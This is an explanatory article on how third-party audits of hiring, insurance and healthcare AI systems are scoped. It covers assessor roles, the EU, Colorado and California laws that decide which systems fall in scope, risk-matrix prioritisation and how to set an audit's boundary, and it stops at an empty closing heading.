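# How third-party audits of high-impact AI systems are scoped in hiring, insurance and healthcare

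## What AI assurance is and who takes part

AI assurance is the work of evaluating an AI system, and the process that produced it, so that other people have grounds to rely on claims about it. Such a claim might be that a tool ranks job applicants without disadvantaging older ones, or that a model picks out the patients who most need follow-up. The company that built the system, the organisation that uses it or an outside specialist firm can do this work. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the British market at more than 524 companies. It treats auditing as a relatively mature specialism within assurance.

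In an audit, someone examines a system against stated criteria and reports the findings. Policymakers want outsiders to carry out audits because a company that checks its own product has reasons to find it sound. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights non-profit, adds that outsiders bring a wider range of expertise. It also cautions that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend. Demand for outside audits is strong for "high-impact" systems, meaning those that help decide who gets a job, an insurance policy or medical treatment.

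### One screening decision and the people around it

Suppose someone applies for a job through an employer's website. Software from an outside vendor rates the CV against the job posting. A recruiter with several hundred applications opens the highest-rated ones first and never reaches this one. The applicant receives a short rejection.

The vendor is the developer, the organisation that builds the AI system. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses it on people. The applicant is the affected person, who has no contract with the developer and may not know that the software exists. An auditor may examine the tool, and a regulator, a public body that enforces the relevant law, may investigate it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between roles inside the organisations. It separates the leaders who set goals from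 the designers who turn those goals into a technical problem, and the staff who install a system from the end-users who act on its output, such as the recruiter.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in a US federal court in San Francisco, involves the same kinds of parties. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software and was rejected for all of them. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports his claim that the software blocked him before employers considered him. In a 10 November filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says it is a vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge". It adds that each customer switches on and configures the features for itself.

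The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate, but its interim rulings already matter to auditors. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) summarises them for employers. The court let the applicants sue Workday as an agent of the employers, but only over what Workday's own AI does, not over screening on criteria an employer chose. It also refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belong to the employers and sit in accounts that Workday is not free to open. An auditor of such a tool therefore has to deal with both the developer, which knows how the rating works, and the deployer, which holds the settings and the records of who applied.

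### First, second and third parties

Assessors also differ in their relationship to the system. The standard definitions come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish jointly. In a first-party assessment, the organisation that provides the system examines it, as when the vendor's own data scientists test the screening tool. In a second-party assessment, someone with a user's interest in the system examines it, such as an employer deciding whether to buy it. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the system. Under these definitions, if the vendor hires a consultant and controls the work, the assessment is still first-party, and if the employer does so, it is second-party.

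Other writers define these categories differently, mostly because they disagree about whether the audited company may pay the auditor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), an article on auditing under European law, classes contractors paid by the developer as second parties and reserves "third-party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, allow the audited company to pay the auditor if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Sources also differ on how to classify regulators. ISO/IEC lists them among second parties because they act for consumers and the public, whereas Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, give the US Food and Drug Administration's review of a medical AI tool as an example of a third-party audit.

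Journalists and academics often test systems without the owner's cooperation. Raji and colleagues credit these outsiders with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic bias, but note that such testing is not conventionally called auditing.

Under the working definition, a third-party auditor is an assessor outside the organisations that build, sell or use the system. This definition doesn't settle how independent the auditor is in practice. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) suggests looking at whether the developer or deployer controls which systems the auditor sees, which questions the auditor may ask and how much of the findings becomes public. New York City's law on hiring tools requires some independence by barring auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in an organisation that did.

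### Audit and assurance

Kim and colleagues take their distinction between audit and assurance from business accounting, where an audit checks a company's statements against the activities they represent, and assurance also examines how the company produces those statements. Under this distinction, an AI audit looks at a system's outcomes, mostly happens after deployment, and tends to be punitive because it looks for failures to comply. AI assurance looks at both the outcomes and the process behind them, can start when the system is only an idea, and is meant to help the organisation improve.

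An audit in this sense would compare how often the screening tool gave high ratings to men and to women last year, and report the gap. Assurance would also cover why the vendor chose its training data, who approved the release and whether anyone has monitored the ratings since.

Some auditors work outside those limits. ISO/IEC lists management systems and processes among the things one can audit. Lam and colleagues, who have carried out audits under New York City's law, check a company's governance and risk assessment as well as its numbers, because they think nobody can judge the numbers without the other two. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, defines an audit as an examination that provides assurance and recommends that it continue through development and deployment. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023)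 describes audits as a possible part of a risk assessment. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that much of what they call assurance was called "audit" by earlier authors.

In most of these usages, an audit is one part of assurance and does not replace the rest, and its requirements are set before the examination, as ISO/IEC notes in its definition of an audit. Lam and colleagues similarly distinguish audits from impact assessments by whether they must reach a determination, such as pass or fail. An impact assessment can end in an open list of concerns. Because the labels are unsettled, a client who orders "an audit" and a client who orders "assurance" may want identical work, so the contract has to specify what the assessor will examine and against which requirements. Some schemes separately assign levels to show how much confidence the findings deserve.

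### The steps of an engagement

Published procedures differ in detail, but the work falls into seven steps.

1. Choose the use case. A use case is one system put to one purpose, on one population, in one decision process. A rating tool that a retailer uses to shortlist warehouse staff is one use case. The same tool shortlisting the retailer's accountants is another, because the applicants and the settings differ.

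2. Fix the boundary. The auditor writes down which versions, populations and dates the audit covers, and where the decision starts and stops. An audit that ends at the software's rating can miss what recruiters do with it.

3. Name the harms. An older applicant might receive lower ratings than an equally qualified younger one. Every applicant loses something if the rating has no connection with how well people do the job. Bogen describes a range of approaches here, from open exploration of whatever might go wrong to the measurement of a single harm with a single metric.

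4. Set the criteria. A criterion is a statement, fixed before testing, that evidence can show to be met or not met. The timing matters because an auditor who chooses a threshold after seeing the results can choose one that the tool passes. Definitions need the same care. Lam and colleagues require a company to justify which event counts as a success for the applicant, since interview rates and hiring rates can give different answers.

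5. Gather evidence. This can include documents, applicant records, interviews with staff and access to the model itself. The UK government reports that companies hold information back for commercial reasons, and sometimes because nobody has told them clearly what an auditor needs.

6. Test. The auditor can run the tests directly or check tests that the company has run. Lam and colleagues build their procedure on checking, partly because auditors may lack critical distance from their own tests. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping.

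7. Report. In the procedure of Lam and colleagues, the auditor publishes whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The report can also state what lay outside the scope.

In practice, auditors return to earlier steps as they learn more about a system. Lam and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool that displays candidates in pages, which makes recruiters much more likely to contact the people on the first page. An auditor may learn this only while reading the company's risk assessment, and would then need to change what the statistical test counts, because reaching the first page may matter more to an applicant than the score.

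A law that sets the criteria for an audit decides part of its scope in advance, and an auditor who tests only those criteria will miss whatever the law leaves out. New York City's law requires at least an analysis of a hiring tool's effects by sex and by race or ethnicity. The applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* also allege discrimination by age and disability, and an audit that met only the city's minimum would have tested neither claim. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says the law's scope appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour.

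### What "risk-based" means

Few organisations can examine every system in equal depth. Lam and colleagues note that many rely on dozens or hundreds of algorithms. Organisations that take a risk-based approach put the most effort where the possible harm is greatest. The Ada Lovelace Institute treats risk as a function of a harm's size and likelihood. Laws apply a related idea when they classify certain uses as high-risk.

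The simplest version multiplies the size of a harm by its likelihood. For example, a hypothetical employer uses a scheduling assistant that delays one applicant in ten by a day and a screening tool that wrongly rejects one in a hundred. If a wrongful rejection counts as 50 times worse than a delay, the screening tool scores 0.5 and the assistant 0.1, so the auditor starts with the screening tool. If a rejection counts as only five times worse, the screening tool scores 0.05 and the auditor starts with the assistant. The error rates can come from data, but setting the weight also requires someone to judge how bad it is to lose a chance at a job.

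For this reason, the Ada Lovelace Institute calls the ranking of risks subjective and stresses the question "a risk to who?". A vendor may think first of lawsuits and reputation, while an applicant may think first of lost wages. The result can therefore depend on who does the ranking. Canada's government has the project team complete its impact questionnaire, which has 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation. A process for England's National Health Service includes a panel of patients, doctors and nurses.

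Risk ranking also means that a system ranked low at first gets little testing, so little evidence appears that could move it up. Raji and colleagues found that public inspections in other industries tend to follow a complaint or a rule of thumb about risk, because regulators lack the capacity to inspect everyone. Complaints are a poor guide in hiring, where applicants may not know that software rated them.

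A system's regular tests can also miss a harm that nobody has named. Raji and colleagues cite the US standards agency's regular tests of facial recognition, which did not measure differences between demographic groups before 2019. Asian and African American people later turned out to be up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Bogen advises against pursuing narrow, specific tests at the expense of broader inquiry. In practice, that means keeping some of the budget for open exploration and for a few systems near the bottom of the ranking.

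### Why hiring, insurance and healthcare differ for an auditor

To learn whether a tool's judgement was right, an auditor needs to know what happened afterwards. Employers see how the people they hire perform, but not how rejected applicants would have done. Insurers likewise see claims only from the people they cover. Hospitals have better evidence, because a patient whom a model marks as low-risk often stays in care and later records may reveal a mistake. However, a missed illness enters those records only if someone tests for it.

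Auditors need data on race and sex to compare groups, and the availability of that data differs by sector. US employers often collect both through voluntary forms, which leaves gaps, and the vendor may have no right to see the answers. Insurers commonly know a customer's sex but often not their race, so an auditor may have to estimate it. Hospitals usually record both, though entries for race can be missing or wrong.

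The fields also differ in who inspected them before AI auditors did. In the United States, state insurance departments already examine insurers' conduct, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews some medical AI before it reaches the market, although Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the agency largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks on limited, retrospective data. No comparable national agency reviews hiring software before it is used, and anti-discrimination agencies and courts mostly act after someone complains. An auditor of a medical device may therefore start with documents that a regulator has already reviewed, while an auditor of a hiring tool often has to gather them from the vendor and the employer.

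## Which AI systems the law puts in scope

Laws on automated decisions mostly use two tests to select the systems they cover. The first is the kind of decision involved. Choosing whom to hire counts, but scheduling an interview usually doesn't. The second is how much the system's output shapes the decision. Software that rejects applicants by itself clearly meets this test, unlike a spell-checker. Most of the legal argument concerns tools in between, such as software that ranks applicants for a recruiter.

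The European Union, Colorado and California combine these tests differently. As of early December 2026, none of the three applied its main duties to hiring tools. Those duties begin on 1 January 2027 in Colorado and California, and in December 2027 in the EU. An auditor who agrees now to examine a company's hiring in 2027 will review decisions subject to new law, and needs to know which systems each law covers.

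### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, reserves its most demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems. Most of these requirements apply to the developer, which the Act calls the provider. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a system is high-risk if it forms part of certain regulated products, or if its purpose falls within one of eight areas in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses.

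Employment is one of those areas. The entry covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It also covers systems that help employers decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to workers' behaviour or traits, or monitor their performance.

Annex III's insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. It therefore excludes models that price car insurance and, as worded, models that only process health claims. Annex III also covers some AI systems used in healthcare, including those that triage emergency patients and those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for healthcare services.

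Medical devices mostly come into scope through the product route. This route applies when the AI is a device, or a safety component of one, under the EU's medical device rules, and those rules require an outside body to assess the device. Diagnostic software normally meets both conditions. A simple device that its maker may certify alone does not become high-risk this way, though it can still be high-risk under Annex III.

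Article 6(3) lets some Annex III systems out again. It exempts a system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for instance by polishing the language of a letter.
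- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or sway the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares material for an assessment, for instance by translating or indexing documents.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health or likely performance at work. Most tools that score job candidates profile people in this way.

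The developer decides whether its own system qualifies for the exemption, and must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market. An auditor can ask for that document and compare it with how customers use the tool. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a human has the final word (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). According to Mondaq, the draft focuses particularly on whether decision-makers systematically rely on rankings or candidate scores. A sales contract stating that the recruiter decides would not settle whether the tool is high-risk.

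### Dates and conformity assessment in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July and postponed its high-risk duties. These now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, according to the leasing industry's federation Leaseurope. Many guides still give the old date of 2 August 2026.

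From then on, every high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. Who performs the check depends on the system. Under Article 43, developers of employment and insurance systems perform it themselves by reviewing their own quality management, technical documentation and development process. This is a first-party assessment in ISO/IEC vocabulary.

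Medical devices that come into scope by the product route go to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. This body checks the AI and ordinary device requirements together. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as remote facial recognition, may need a notified body. Their developers can avoid this assessment by fully applying the official technical standards, where those exist.

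Under the AI Act, some deployers, such as insurers that use AI to price life or health insurance, must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it, but they can do this without outside help. The Act requires no third-party audit of a hiring tool or an insurance pricing model. It does require an outside assessment of many medical devices, but the notified body that carries it out assesses the product, not how a particular hospital uses it.

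### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law, SB 24-205, in May 2024 but never applied it. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) recounts its history. The law would have required risk-management programmes, yearly impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Industry objected, the legislature delayed the start date, and on 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law. The US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side (Holland & Knight, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement.

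The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mostly requires disclosure. Developers must give deployers documentation on a tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Deployers must notify people that they use such a tool and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain the tool's role in it. The person can then request a human review, which the deployer must offer where commercially reasonable. Developers and deployers must both keep records for at least three years.

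According to Davis Polk, the legislature dropped several requirements, including risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. The new text does not require third-party audits or bias testing. Auditors will have less evidence as a result. Under the 2024 law, a deployer would have had a new impact assessment to give an auditor each year. Now the auditor may find only notices, version records and whatever the developer chose to document.

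Litigation does not appear to have suspended Colorado's new law. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports a suspension but traces it to xAI's suit against the 2024 law. It also lists impact assessments among the new duties, although the enacted text contains none. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's pending challenge could delay the replacement. However, the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page gives 1 January 2027 as the start date and mentions no suspension. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) gave the same date in *A view from DC* on 20 November.

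#### Which decisions count in Colorado

Colorado's SB 26-189 applies to technology that processes personal data and produces outputs such as scores, rankings or recommendations, if those outputs materially influence a "consequential decision" about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential government services. Routine scheduling, customer-service triage and advertising don't count, so the law doesn't cover software that selects who sees a job advertisement, although the EU's employment entry lists it.

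The act covers less than its list of sectors suggests. An insurer that is subject to Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms counts as compliant in its insurance business. Most of the act does not apply to hospitals, health plans and other organisations under the federal health privacy law HIPAA, although they must give patients a general notice that they use such technology. Medical devices under the Food and Drug Administration's oversight are also exempt. The exemptions for insurers and HIPAA organisations do not extend to employment. The act therefore largely excludes a Denver hospital's model for choosing which patients get follow-up calls, but it can cover the software that ranks applicants for the hospital's nursing jobs.

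#### What "materially influence" means

An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minimal ("non-de minimis") factor and affects the outcome. The statute leaves it to the attorney general to clarify this test, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two versions in August. The broader version excludes an output only if its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental. The narrower version excludes an output if it was not a substantial factor, which may be the case when independent information played a significantly larger role.

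Both versions presume material influence when the output concerns the person affected by the decision, the decision-maker reviewed the output or worked from data the system had screened, and the decision is consistent with the output. A deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence. Under the narrower version, this can include evidence that someone with the necessary knowledge and authority reviewed substantial other information that supported the decision.

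Byte Back (2026) judged that the narrower version would make it easier for companies to argue that the law doesn't cover them. The department later adopted that version in an interim draft of 6 October, according to Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, submitted for the US Chamber of Commerce. The attorney general must adopt final rules on disclosure and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, but the statute makes rules on material influence optional.

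### California's privacy rules

California regulates automated decisions under its consumer privacy law, and the regulations apply only to businesses that the law already covers. A business is covered if it meets any one of three thresholds, which Zweifel-Keegan puts at roughly $28 million in annual revenue, the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's act has no size threshold and applies to non-profits.

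California also sets a higher bar for influence. Its rules cover a system only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For a human to count as involved, that person must:

1. know how to interpret and use the output;
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
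3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A recruiter who approves whatever the software suggests would not meet the second requirement, even with full authority to overrule it.

These rules cover decisions about lending and financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They do not cover insurance, so a model that sets premiums is out of scope even if no human is involved.

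A business with a covered system must give notice before using it, explain its decisions on request, and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. An exception covers tools that only assess whether an applicant can do the job, provided the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that wants to rely on the exception has good reason to commission tests of both points, but the rules on automated decisions do not require a third-party audit. California's privacy regulations separately require some businesses to assess privacy risks and audit their cybersecurity. The business does the risk assessment itself, and the cybersecurity audit does not cover whether a hiring tool is fair.

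### One résumé ranker under three definitions

Suppose a large company is hiring accountants in Dublin, Denver and Los Angeles when all three laws apply. It receives 400 applications in each city. Software ranks the applicants by how well their CVs match the job. A recruiter reads the top 50 CVs, invites ten people to interview and rejects the rest.

The ranker is high-risk in Dublin because it evaluates candidates, a use listed in the employment entry. It also profiles them by predicting how well they would suit the work, so under the profiling rule it would remain high-risk even if the developer argued that the ranking only prepares for the recruiter's assessment.

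In Denver, the answer can differ between applicants. Nobody read the CVs of the 350 people at the bottom. The ranking concerned them and determined what the recruiter saw, and a low rank is consistent with a rejection, so the presumption applies. The company has no independent review to rebut it. Its case would be stronger if those applicants had also lacked a required accounting licence and it had always rejected people without one. For the 40 applicants the recruiter rejected after reading their CVs, the company can argue that the CVs mattered much more than the ranks. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, notes that hiring from the top of a ranked list would trigger the presumption.

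In Los Angeles, the company would say that a recruiter is involved. That may be right for the top 50, if the recruiter understands the ranking and can depart from it. The claim is weak for the other 350, because nobody analysed any other information about them. Even if the recruiter reviewed the list as a whole, looking at these people's ranks is not, on a plain reading of the three requirements, a review of the other relevant information about them.

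If the recruiter reads all 400 CVs alongside the ranking and often departs from it, the tool would fall out of scope in California, and probably in Colorado under the narrower version of the rules. Colorado's broader version would make the tool harder to exclude, because an output can count even when other factors mattered more. The tool's status in the EU would not change, because the profiling rule depends on what the tool does, not on how carefully the recruiter reads the CVs.

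| | EU AI Act | Colorado SB 26-189 | California privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (products) | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Influence needed | Presumed for Annex III uses, unless Article 6(3) applies | More than a minimal factor, and affects the outcome | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Insurance | Life and health: risk assessment and pricing | Listed, but most insurers count as compliant under another law | Not covered |
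| Recruiter reads top 50 of 400 CVs | In scope | In scope, at least for the 350 unread | Probably in scope for the 350 unread |
| Recruiter reads all 400 CVs closely | In scope | Probably out, under the October draft | Out of scope |
| Third-party audit of a hiring tool | Not required | Not required | Not required |

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent audit of some hiring tools. An employer in Denver or Los Angeles that commissions such an audit usually does so because of a contract, a lawsuit or its own caution.

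### How high the threshold should be

Business groups want Colorado to adopt a threshold closer to California's. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) calls Colorado's statutory standard significantly lower than California's and expects the vague wording to disrupt routine business and discourage innovation. The securities industry's trade group, SIFMA (2026), asks Colorado to accept that software that only sorts cases for human review does not materially influence a decision.

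Crenshaw objects that Colorado's draft would presume the software influenced a decision even when a trained reviewer studied the evidence, formed an independent view and reached the same answer. The presumption would therefore apply more often to more accurate tools. Crenshaw argues that the draft mistakes correlation for causation and gives employers less reason to pay for careful human review.

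Consumer groups worry instead that the law will cover too few systems. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, reports telling Colorado's October hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. If the threshold for coverage is high, an employer can avoid the law by adding a human reviewer, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that person reads anything beyond the score. Rejected applicants are in the worst position to check, because an employer that decides its tool is out of scope doesn't have to send them the notice that would have told them about the software.

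SIFMA's request looks weak when applied to the ranker. Sorting cases for human review is harmless if a human then reviews them all, but in the first version of the example, the ranking determined which 350 people nobody would consider. Crenshaw is right that agreement between a reviewer and a tool proves little in a single case, but an auditor can learn more by comparing many decisions made with and without the ranking in view.

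For example, the company could hide the ranking from recruiters for a random half of its vacancies and have them read every CV in both halves. Suppose recruiters interview an average of 16 of the tool's top 20 candidates when they see the ranking and nine when they don't. Recruiters would then have chosen about nine of those candidates anyway, and the difference of seven is a fair estimate of the ranking's influence, provided there are enough vacancies to rule out chance. Neither state requires an employer to run such a comparison before deciding that its tool falls outside the law.

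## How auditors choose among systems and set the boundary of an audit

An auditor can only choose among AI systems that somebody has listed. Many organisations keep such a list, called an AI inventory, for their own risk management, but it is usually incomplete, so an audit plan based on it can miss the system that most needs examining.

### Building an inventory

NIST, the US standards agency, describes an AI inventory as a database of material about an organisation's AI systems. It can hold technical documentation, links to source code, incident response plans and contact details for the people responsible. NIST advises putting a specific person or team in charge of the inventory. It prefers that the organisation list every system, but would accept a list of the high-risk ones as a minimum. That shorter list may include only the systems managers already worry about, because someone has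 to look at a system before judging its risk.

Each entry in an inventory used for an audit should describe a use case, including the decision the output feeds into, the people affected, the supplier, the version, the settings and what staff do with the output. US insurance regulators ask insurers for some of this information by questionnaire. Grouping similar uses saves work but can hide differences between them. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024), which drew on more than 60 companies, found that a growing number assess several "comparable" uses together, with little guidance on what counts as comparable.

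Purchase records and software contracts are the obvious place to start, but they tend to miss two kinds of AI. The first is a feature added to software the organisation already owns. For example, an update to a hospital's staff-records database may add a feature that ranks job applicants, without a new contract. The second is a chatbot that staff use on their own initiative. A claims reviewer who pastes a doctor's letter into a chatbot and works from the summary has changed how the health plan decides claims. An auditor may find more of these uses by asking staff how they do a task than by asking which AI tools they use, since staff may not think of a summary button as AI.

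Many of the companies Berrick consulted struggled to get information about systems they had bought. Some suppliers withhold it to protect trade secrets. In other cases, the salesperson doesn't know the answer, or the supplier has learned little from the company that built the underlying model. Berrick also notes that customers may ask fewer questions of well-known suppliers, which can leave sparse records on widely used products.

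### Scoring five systems at a hospital group

Suppose a hospital group that also runs a health plan has five systems in its inventory. The group picks a realistic harm for each system and rates the harm's severity and likelihood from 1 to 5. It then multiplies the two ratings, a method NIST calls typical.

The group borrows its likelihood scale from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), in which each step up means the harm is ten times as likely. A 5 means the harm reaches more than one in ten of the people the system handles, a 4 means between one in 100 and one in ten, and a 1 means fewer than one in 10,000.

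| System | Harm rated | Severity | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims-review model | The plan refuses to pay for treatment a member needs | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Résumé ranker | Nobody reads a qualified nurse's application | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Sepsis alert | A patient with sepsis gets no alert and receives treatment late | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Interview scheduler | An applicant gets an unusable slot and has to rebook | 2 | 5 | 10 |
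| No-show predictor | The clinic double-books a patient and sends them home unseen | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The sepsis alert ties with the interview scheduler, though few people would accept that missing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, matters as much as a badly timed interview.

Suppose the group monitors 40,000 patients a year and one in 2,000, or 20 patients, comes to serious harm because the alert failed. Suppose also that the scheduler handles 6,000 applicants and gives one in five an unusable slot, so 1,200 people have to rebook. The tie is justified only if one case of late sepsis treatment is exactly 60 times as bad as one rebooked interview, and nobody at the group made that judgement.

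### Why the scores mislead

Multiplying two ranks gives a number with no defined meaning, because a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes 24 problems with this kind of scoring and with risk matrices, the grids that sort risks by severity and likelihood.

The same systems can even fall in a different order depending on how the group numbers its ranks. Krisper lists several common numberings. If the ranks run from 0 to 4, the sepsis alert, the scheduler and the no-show predictor all score 4. If the numbers double at each step, from 1 to 16, the sepsis alert ties with the résumé ranker at 32.

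Multiplying the ratings also gives different risks the same score. Two five-point scales allow 25 combinations but only 14 different products. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which concerns radiotherapy, warns that such scores are particularly misleading when a harm is severe but rare, or mild but common. It also rejects averaging several people's ratings. If a nurse rates the sepsis alert's severity at 5 and a software manager rates it at 3, an average of 4 hides a disagreement that the auditor ought to look into.

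Cox (2008) showed mathematically, in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. Cox also found that relying on a matrix can be worse than choosing at random when severe harms tend to be rare and mild ones common, as they do with the sepsis alert and the scheduler.

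### Adding a severity floor

One remedy is a severity floor, a rule that any system capable of the worst kind of harm gets a full examination whatever its likelihood score. This rule moves the sepsis alert to the front of the queue and leaves the scheduler where it was. Similarly, according to Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 24*, a company that has to set priorities under the UN's guiding principles for business should start with the harms that are most severe, or that delay would make irreversible.

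The group could instead give severity more weight in the formula, an option that *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (2025) describes for medical AI. Squaring the severity rating, for instance, breaks the tie by giving the sepsis alert 50 and the scheduler 20. But a fatal harm with a likelihood of 1, which a severity floor would catch, would score only 25, behind the no-show predictor's 27.

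A severity floor is a value judgement, and it doesn't suit every kind of harm. Krisper retells an example from Cox in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. A US military risk matrix ranks the weekly spill higher, although the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week. A severity floor would make that error worse, because spilled fuel adds up. Harms to separate people arguably don't add up this way. The 1,200 applicants each suffer a nuisance, and none is hurt as badly as a patient whose sepsis goes untreated. Someone who believes enough small harms can outweigh a grave one will see less reason for a floor.

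The rule also gives departments a reason to rate severity as 4 instead of 5, because a 5 triggers an audit. Krisper describes a similar incentive in car safety, where moving a borderline hazard down one class can halve the cost of developing the product. The group can limit underrating by defining a 5 in advance, for example as death or permanent injury, and by having clinicians from another department check the rating.

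Krisper would drop the ranks and estimate risks as ranges of real quantities with probabilities. This is better where good records exist, as they might for the scheduler. However, Berrick found that companies have trouble judging likelihood because users and surroundings change after a system goes live. A floor avoids this problem because it requires no likelihood estimate.

### What else should move a system up the list

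An auditor needs to know more than a harm's severity and likelihood. The UNGP Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact* treats a harm as severe because of its gravity, the number of people it could affect, or the difficulty of restoring them to their earlier position. Recording these factors separately is safer in an audit plan. If auditors included the number of people in the severity rating, a tool that could kill a few patients with a rare disease might fall below the severity floor for an audit.

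Some of the group's systems differ more clearly in how reversible their harms are than in their scores. A member can appeal a refused claim and may get the money back, though delaying treatment during the appeal can do lasting damage. An applicant whose CV nobody read usually has no way to get the vacancy reopened.

The degree of automation matters because a person may catch an error before it does harm. The group should still rate each system as if nobody will catch its errors. Berrick distinguishes inherent risk, which exists before any safeguards, from the residual risk left after them. If the group lowers the claims model's rating because nurses review its output, it assumes the reviews work, which an audit should test.

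Known complaints are a good reason to move a system up, but their absence is a weak reason to move one down.

### Where the audited system ends

After choosing a system, the auditor must decide how much of it to examine. In the health plan, a commercial language model summarises the doctor's letter, the claims-review model flags claims that look medically unnecessary, and a nurse decides whether to refuse payment. The boundary could include only the claims-review model, all the software, or the whole process, including the nurse's decision.

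Suppose the auditor collects 1,000 claims that the plan should have paid. When clinicians write the summaries, the claims-review model wrongly flags 40 of them. When the language model writes the summaries, it sometimes omits a relevant diagnosis, and the number of wrong flags rises to 70. The nurses approve 20 of those 70 claims and refuse 50. The error rate is therefore 4% if the audit covers only the claims-review model, 7% if it also includes the language model, and 5% if it includes the nurses as well.

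Only the 5% figure measures what happens to members, so the whole process is the best boundary if the auditor can get access to it. The other two figures help explain the result, since they show that 30 of the wrong flags come from the summaries and that the nurses catch fewer than a third of the mistakes that reach them.

The boundary of an audit is harder to maintain when the product includes a general-purpose model. For example, a health plan might use a product that combines a claims-review model with a language model that summarizes letters. The language model's developer may update it without consulting the health plan, and the summaries can then change while the claims-review model stays the same. The auditor may never see how the developer trained the language model, but can compare its summaries with the original letters. The audit report should state the version of each model, the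 instructions given to the language model and the threshold for flagging a claim.

The dates an audit covers matter for the same reason. An audit of claims from January to March provides little evidence about decisions in June if the language model changed in April. Andrew Burt of the audit firm bnh.ai said in VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* that one-time audits help only up to a point, because data and models change and companies use the same models for secondary purposes.

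The auditor also has to define the population the audit covers. Insurers' records of decided claims omit members whose doctors never submitted a claim because they expected a refusal. In hiring, the auditor has to decide whether to include people who abandoned the application, and whether to test each job separately or pool the jobs.

### What research on wider audits has found

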